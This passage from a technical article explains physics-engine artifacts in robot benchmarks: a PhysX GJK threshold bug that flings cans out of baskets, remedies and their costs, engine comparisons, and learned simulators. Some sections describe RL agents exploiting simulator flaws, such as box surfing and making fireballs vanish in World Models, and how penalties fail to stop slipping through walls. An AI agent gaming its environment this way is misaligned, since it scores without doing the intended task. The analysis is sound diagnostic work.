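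Because the stress test began with real overlaps, it shows how an engine responds to an overlap but not how often overlaps arise. In RoboTwin, most of the overlaps were false, and Zhou and colleagues traced them to a single number in PhysX 5.3.1.

PhysX finds the closest points of two convex shapes with an algorithm called GJK. The algorithm subtracts points on one shape from points on the other and looks for the difference closest to zero. Along the way it keeps a small triangle of such differences and replaces its corners with better ones. A triangle that is almost a line causes rounding trouble, so the code replaces it with one of its edges. PhysX 5.3.1 did this whenever

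$$\lVert ab \times ac \rVert^2 \le 2^{-23} \approx 1.19 \times 10^{-7},$$

where *ab* and *ac* are two sides of the triangle in metres.

For a right triangle with two legs of length *L*, the left side is $L^4$. PhysX therefore discarded every such triangle with legs shorter than 1.86 cm, even though its shape was far from a line. The constant is the relative precision of the numbers PhysX computes with. That is a sensible limit for a ratio but not for a squared area, which depends on the unit of length. A triangle with 1.8 cm legs fails the test in metres but would pass in centimetres, where $L^4$ is 10.5.

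Once GJK has discarded a good triangle, it can stop early with two points that are not the closest. PhysX uses these points to select the contact faces and may select the far side of a basket wall, which makes the can appear to have come through the wall. The reported overlap equals the gap between the pieces plus the thickness of one of them, so the false overlap grows as the can gets farther from the wall. When the can reached 22 m/s, the two pieces were 21 mm apart and PhysX reported an overlap of 27.5 mm.

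Thin-walled containers are prone to these artifacts because simulators usually build hollow objects from small convex pieces. RoboTwin's basket, for example, consists of 54 pieces. This explains why the artifacts are concentrated in tasks with baskets and bowls.

PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to $2^{-46}$, which corresponds to legs of 0.35 mm. The researchers recomputed 24 contacts outside the simulator, 20 of them false and four real. The old threshold reproduced all 20 false contacts, while the new one produced none of them and left the depth of the real ones unchanged. The researchers then changed the threshold in RoboTwin's engine and collected new episodes.

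| Runs on RoboTwin | Successes, released engine | Successes, repaired engine | Episodes with an artifact, released | Episodes with an artifact, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, five container tasks | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 12 | 0 |
| HyVLA, five container tasks | 269 of 300 | 290 of 300 | 40 | 1 |
| Scripted demonstration, can in basket | 51 of 60 | 59 of 60 | 18 | 1 |
| Scripted demonstration, three bowls | 30 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 6 | 0 |

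With the repair, the artifacts almost disappear. LingBot-VA's success rate also rises, but that gain alone could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Of the 83 scenes it attempted in both engines, it succeeded in eight only with the repair and in two only without it. HyVLA's results are more convincing because its sample is larger and its failures fell from 31 to 10. The repair doesn't seem to harm performance on other tasks. On 39 of them, LingBot-VA succeeded in 719 of 780 episodes with the repair and 721 without it.

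The researchers also compared how five models performed in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. HyVLA ranked first in the released engine but fourth on the robot. The repair raised the rank correlation between simulation and robot from 0.40 to 0.97. The higher correlation is uncertain, because the top four models succeeded in 24, 23, 21 and 20 of 30 real attempts, and their order could easily change in a second trial. Also, one of the three real tasks, stacking blocks, was not among the five simulated tasks.

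A simpler workaround is to have PhysX compute contacts for fewer pairs of shapes. It computes them only for shapes within a set distance of each other, called the contact offset, which RoboTwin sets to 10 mm per shape. Lowering this to 1 mm for the objects and containers cut the affected episodes from 12 to 6 out of 100. The engine still contains the faulty calculation but runs it less often.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed RoboDojo, which runs PhysX on a GPU with different contact code. A test tube leaning on a rack shot off at 2.6 m/s after PhysX reported a contact about 13 mm deep with a wall less than 5 mm thick. Repeating the step on a CPU eliminated the contact, as did replacing the rack's surface mesh with convex pieces. Because convex pieces had caused the problem in RoboTwin, these cases don't support a general rule about collision shapes, except that thin walls are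 worth testing separately.

### The price of a limit on every contact

A depenetration limit needs no access to the engine's code, so it is the obvious first remedy. As the replays of the thrown can showed, it works well around a single artifact. Leaving it on for a whole episode is another matter, as LingBot-VA's results show:

| Task | Without the limit | Limit of 1 m/s throughout | Released engine, later run | Repaired engine |
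|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can in basket | 67 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Stack three bowls | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Stack two bowls | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Bread in basket | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Various objects in basket | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The limit helps where artifacts are common and does the most harm on the last task, where HyVLA's successes also fell from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22. Seven of HyVLA's 102 episodes with the limit still contained an artifact, because PhysX kept reporting false overlaps and the limit only slowed their removal. Successes at opening a microwave, which involves no container, fell from 15 to 10 out of 20.

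When the can had a mass of 100 g throughout the episode, LingBot-VA's success rate on the can task rose from 74.4% to 95.6%. This gain seems larger than the stress test would suggest, since PhysX threw a can of that mass from 90% of the poses. The heavier can flies only half as far, which may keep some cans in the basket, or it may settle in places where false contacts are less likely. Zhou and colleagues don't establish whether either explanation is correct. Raising the mass would still be reasonable if the new value matched the real object's, but it would be a poor way to repair a collision detector.

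### Artifact rates across benchmarks

The audit found far more artifacts on the benchmarks that run on PhysX. XR-1 and HyVLA are both models that turn images and an instruction into actions.

| Benchmark | Engine | Policy | Episodes with an artifact | Rate | Fastest object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin | PhysX | LingBot-VA | 80 of 2,060 | 3.9% | 21.8 m/s |
| RoboDojo | PhysX | XR-1 | 7 of 40 | 17.5% | 6.3 m/s |
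| LIBERO | MuJoCo | π0.5 | 2 of 400 | 0.5% | 1.57 m/s |
| RoboCasa | MuJoCo | XR-1 | 5 of 300 | 1.7% | 1.19 m/s |

A benchmark's rate depends partly on how many of its tasks involve containers, so these results don't rank the engines. Of RoboTwin's 80 affected episodes, 59 come from the five container tasks, which make up an eighth of the total. On the other 45 tasks the rate is 21 of 1,800, or 1.2%, slightly below RoboCasa's. The policies also differ in how often they get an object to its container.

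The detector is also less likely to flag soft contacts. It ignores objects slower than 0.5 m/s, and in the stress test MuJoCo typically pushed the can out at 0.56 m/s, just above that cutoff. If both engines produced the same number of false overlaps, the detector would miss many of MuJoCo's because the objects would be moving too slowly.

LIBERO's low rate of 0.5% covers only the time after the policy takes over. In 130 of the 400 episodes, objects started inside the floor or a table, and MuJoCo then pushed them out. Counting these episodes would raise the rate to more than 32%. A fair comparison requires the same objects and starting poses in both engines, as in the stress test, and ideally a robot making the same movements.

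### Time step and integrator

The best-known comparison of engines on identical models is over a decade old. In *Simulation Tools for Model-Based Robotics*, Erez, Tassa and Todorov (2015) simulated a robot hand that gripped a capsule while its arm swung around. They repeated the run with step lengths that differed by factors of two and recorded the longest step at which the hand still held the capsule at the end.

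| Engine | Longest step that kept the grasp |
|---|---|
| MuJoCo | 16 ms |
| PhysX | 2 ms |
| ODE | 0.25 ms |
| Bullet | 0.03 ms |

All four engines held the capsule when the time steps were short enough, so the grip should hold under each engine's physics model. With longer steps, the researchers write, the engines "effectively simulate a different physics model which can no longer hold the object". A capsule that slips out this way falls at normal speed, so neither a speed limit nor an energy budget would flag it. A benchmark would count the drop as a failure of the policy.

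Erez, Tassa and Todorov say that they develop MuJoCo, and they chose a task of the kind it was built for. RoboTwin runs PhysX with a 4 ms step, twice the longest that worked in their 2015 comparison. The engines have changed since then, so this is at most a reason to check whether the step is too long. All moving bodies in the comparison were spheres or capsules, so it could not have revealed an error like the one in PhysX's treatment of small convex pieces.

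The researchers also tested whether a better integrator helps. For each engine, they computed a reference trajectory with a step of 1/64 ms and measured how far runs with longer steps strayed from it over short stretches. They ran MuJoCo with an Euler integrator that updates velocity before position, and with a fourth-order Runge-Kutta method. On a swinging chain without contacts, Runge-Kutta was orders of magnitude more accurate and conserved energy far better. With contacts, the advantage disappeared. Le Lidec and colleagues explain that higher-order formulas rely on forces changing smoothly, but forces jump when bodies touch.

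A better integrator is thus a good fix for Sims's twitching swimmers, which gained speed in open water, but it would help much less with the soft robots that bounced off the ground during long time steps. For those, the designer has to shorten the time step or change the contact model. Shortening it from 4 ms to 0.5 ms requires eight times as many steps, which is practical for an evaluation of a few hundred episodes but makes a training run inconveniently long.

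Some engines gained stability by ignoring certain forces. Erez and colleagues report that PhysX and Havok at the time ignored Coriolis forces. A tumbling brick should change its axis of rotation in flight, because its angular momentum stays constant while its orientation changes. Without these forces, its angular velocity stays constant and its angular momentum drifts. The free-flight test would flag every such tumble, regardless of what the policy had learned.

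In 2015, no engine was best at everything. Engines that store each body's position separately conserved linear momentum better than MuJoCo, which stores joint angles, and ODE was fastest at simulating a pile of loose capsules. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) relates such differences to the engines' origins: developers built ODE, Bullet and PhysX mainly for animation and games, where motion has to look plausible, but built robotics engines such as MuJoCo and Drake for physical fidelity.

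A newer comparison, *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026), is less favorable to MuJoCo. It presents a method that builds bodies from spheres and reports positional accuracy similar to MuJoCo's across seven tests. When friction and applied forces were varied, MuJoCo appeared to need a shorter time step to stay stable in some cases. In a test with a rabbit-shaped body, a mesh-based contact model produced unstable forces that built up over time. These results also come from people promoting their own method, but both comparisons suggest that a step length can be trusted only for the shapes, friction and forces it has been tested with.

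### Ruling out overlaps

Continuous collision detection prevents fast bodies from passing through walls between time steps. Like the swept test, it computes when a moving body first meets an obstacle, but the engine does this during the simulation and applies the contact at that moment. This takes extra computation for each body, so many engines let the user enable it only for fast ones.

The method wouldn't have helped with the can, which moved less than a millimetre before the false contact. It also doesn't help with objects that start the episode inside the floor, or with a ramp that an agent slowly presses into a soft wall.

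Rigid IPC, a research simulator, guarantees that no step ends with two bodies intersecting. It adds a repulsive force that grows without limit as the gap between bodies closes, and it shortens any movement that would make them cross. Zhou and colleagues ran 13 difficult contact scenes from Rigid IPC's test collection for five seconds each. In Rigid IPC, bodies always stayed more than 0.09 mm apart. No body in Rigid IPC or MuJoCo moved much faster than free fall could explain.

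PhysX failed one of the 13 scenes. A heavy cube landed on a light one and overlapped it by 32 mm, and the light cube left at 63 m/s, almost five times the free-fall speed. Correcting the GJK threshold made no difference because the cubes really did overlap. Fixing the collision detector therefore can't always replace a limit on depenetration. In Rigid IPC, the same two cubes came to rest.

Thirteen scenes from Rigid IPC's own collection are a small and favourable sample, and the comparison doesn't include computing times. The guarantee requires solving an optimisation problem with collision checks at every step, which makes it hard to use for billions of training steps. It also requires a starting state without intersections, so Rigid IPC couldn't start from the 650 LIBERO states with objects inside their supports. An error message at that point would have exposed the wrong heights on the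 first run.

### Remedies in the task

Designers who can't change the engine can still change the arena or the rules. For example, thicker walls prevent points from skipping through them between time steps, up to a known speed. With a 4 ms step, making a wall 10 cm thick instead of 2 cm raises the speed a point needs to skip it from 5 to 25 m/s. If no agent can get near 25 m/s, none can skip the wall, deliberately or by accident. Thick walls also make it harder to press an object through slowly. Designers can thicken the edge of an arena this way, but not a basket that has to match a real one.

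A penalty for leaving the arena does not fix the simulator flaw that makes leaving possible, as with the ramps in hide-and-seek. The program also has to detect the violation to apply the penalty, so the designer needs a state check anyway.

Ending the episode at an impossible state prevents the agent from benefiting from that state later, but the agent may lose fewer points by ending the episode early. Suppose a robot loses one point per second until it reaches a distant goal, in episodes of up to 60 seconds. If it slips through a wall after five seconds, and the episode ends with a penalty of 10 points, it loses 15 points in total. A robot that keeps searching and never finds the goal loses 60. Training would then favour slipping through the wall over searching unsuccessfully. To prevent this, the penalty has to exceed the most the agent could lose by continuing the episode.

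Capping speeds hides a flaw most thoroughly. Zhou and colleagues tried reducing the object's speed to 2 m/s after any step in which it exceeded that limit. When they replayed failed episodes with this cap from the first step, 14 of 21 artifact failures on the can task became successes, but none of the 12 failures at stacking three bowls did. PhysX still reported overlaps that didn't exist, and 2 m/s is evidently enough to ruin a stack. With the cap in place, a check for speeds above 2 m/s can no longer detect the flaw.

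Randomised physics means varying masses, friction or solver settings between episodes. It discourages an exploit that works only under certain values. If the exploit works in a share *q* of the versions and gains *B* points there, while the attempt costs *C* points in the others, it still pays on average when

$$q > \frac{C}{B + C}.$$

If the exploit gains 100 when it works and loses 10 when it fails, trying it every time is beneficial on average as long as it works in more than about 9% of the versions. A policy that can detect which version it is in may do even better by trying the exploit only where it works.

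To help, randomisation also has to affect the flaw. Multiplying the can's mass by ten barely changed how often PhysX threw it, and varying the friction would not alter the GJK threshold. Box surfing in hide-and-seek would also remain possible, because the agents could apply the force it depended on without a foothold. Varying the size of the basket's pieces might have changed the number of false contacts, but probably nobody would have thought of doing so without already suspecting the collision detector.

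### Testing the engine first

Many of these errors can be detected before any policy exists. In tests of four engines, *PHYFU*, which checks engines against physical laws, found more than 5,000 inputs that led to incorrect results, though many of these inputs may share a cause.

A simulator can be tested without knowing the correct output, by checking how the output changes when the input changes. Enlarging two shapes and the gap between them tenfold should also increase the computed distance tenfold. PhysX 5.3.1 could fail this test because it used a fixed threshold, measured in metres to the fourth power. Exchanging the two shapes should leave the distance unchanged, and moving the whole scene sideways should leave the motion unchanged apart from rounding.

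Zhou and colleagues note that neither *PHYFU* nor PhysiXFails, the later study of failures in applications, examines robot policies' scores. An engine bug may therefore be real but irrelevant to a benchmark, or it may be triggered only by a combination of shapes unique to that benchmark's baskets.

For this reason, it makes sense to test with the task's own objects. The 300 poses in the stress test amount to only 150 seconds of simulated time. Running the same test from poses without any overlap could reveal false contacts, since overlap couldn't explain any sudden motion. For a broader search, the designer could train a policy to maximise the energy that the motors and gravity don't account for, then fix any exploits this reveals before the real training begins.

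Standard tools give little help in measuring how deeply simulated objects overlap, so users who want this information have to log it themselves. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the contact sensor in Isaac Lab reports force, duration and an average contact point, but doesn't measure how good the contact is. The survey also reports that the paper introducing Isaac Gym, an earlier NVIDIA simulator, never uses the word "penetration".

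### Learned simulators

The simulator can also be a neural network trained on recorded episodes to predict the next state or image from the current one and the agent's action. Such a network has no collision detector or contact solver to repair, and its equations don't ensure that energy stays constant or that objects continue to exist. Its predictions are worst in situations that are rare in the recordings, and an agent trained inside it may learn to seek out those situations.

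In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a network to imitate a game, using recordings of play. In the game, monsters across a room shoot fireballs at the player, whose score is the number of time steps it survives. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained an agent entirely inside the network. In some runs, the agent moved in ways that kept the monsters from shooting at all or made fireballs vanish as they began to form.

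Their remedy was to make the predictions more random. A parameter called the temperature controls how much chance enters each predicted step. After training agents at different temperatures, they tested them in the actual game:

| Temperature | Mean score in the learned simulator | Mean score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
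| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent scored almost perfectly in the learned simulator but slightly worse in the actual game than random actions, which averaged 210. Raising the temperature added randomness, which made it harder for the agent to exploit the network's errors. Above a temperature of 1.15, the learned game apparently became too erratic for the agent to learn well. Adding randomness this way is another form of randomised physics and has the same limitation, because someone still has to choose how much to add. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature because they could test the agent in the actual game.

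The vanishing fireballs would pass any speed or energy check that considered only the objects present. To catch them, a check would have to follow each object and flag any that disappears without hitting anything. This is easy if the network predicts a list of objects, but hard if it predicts only images, because someone must first extract positions and velocities from them. The gap between 2,086 and 193 would be easier to find, but measuring it requires a trusted simulator or the real system.

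A network trained on an engine's output can also reproduce the engine's errors. A simulator trained on LingBot-VA's recordings from the five container tasks would probably predict that cans sometimes jump out of baskets, and correcting the threshold in PhysX afterwards would not change that prediction. Its developers would have to fix the engine and then record the episodes again.
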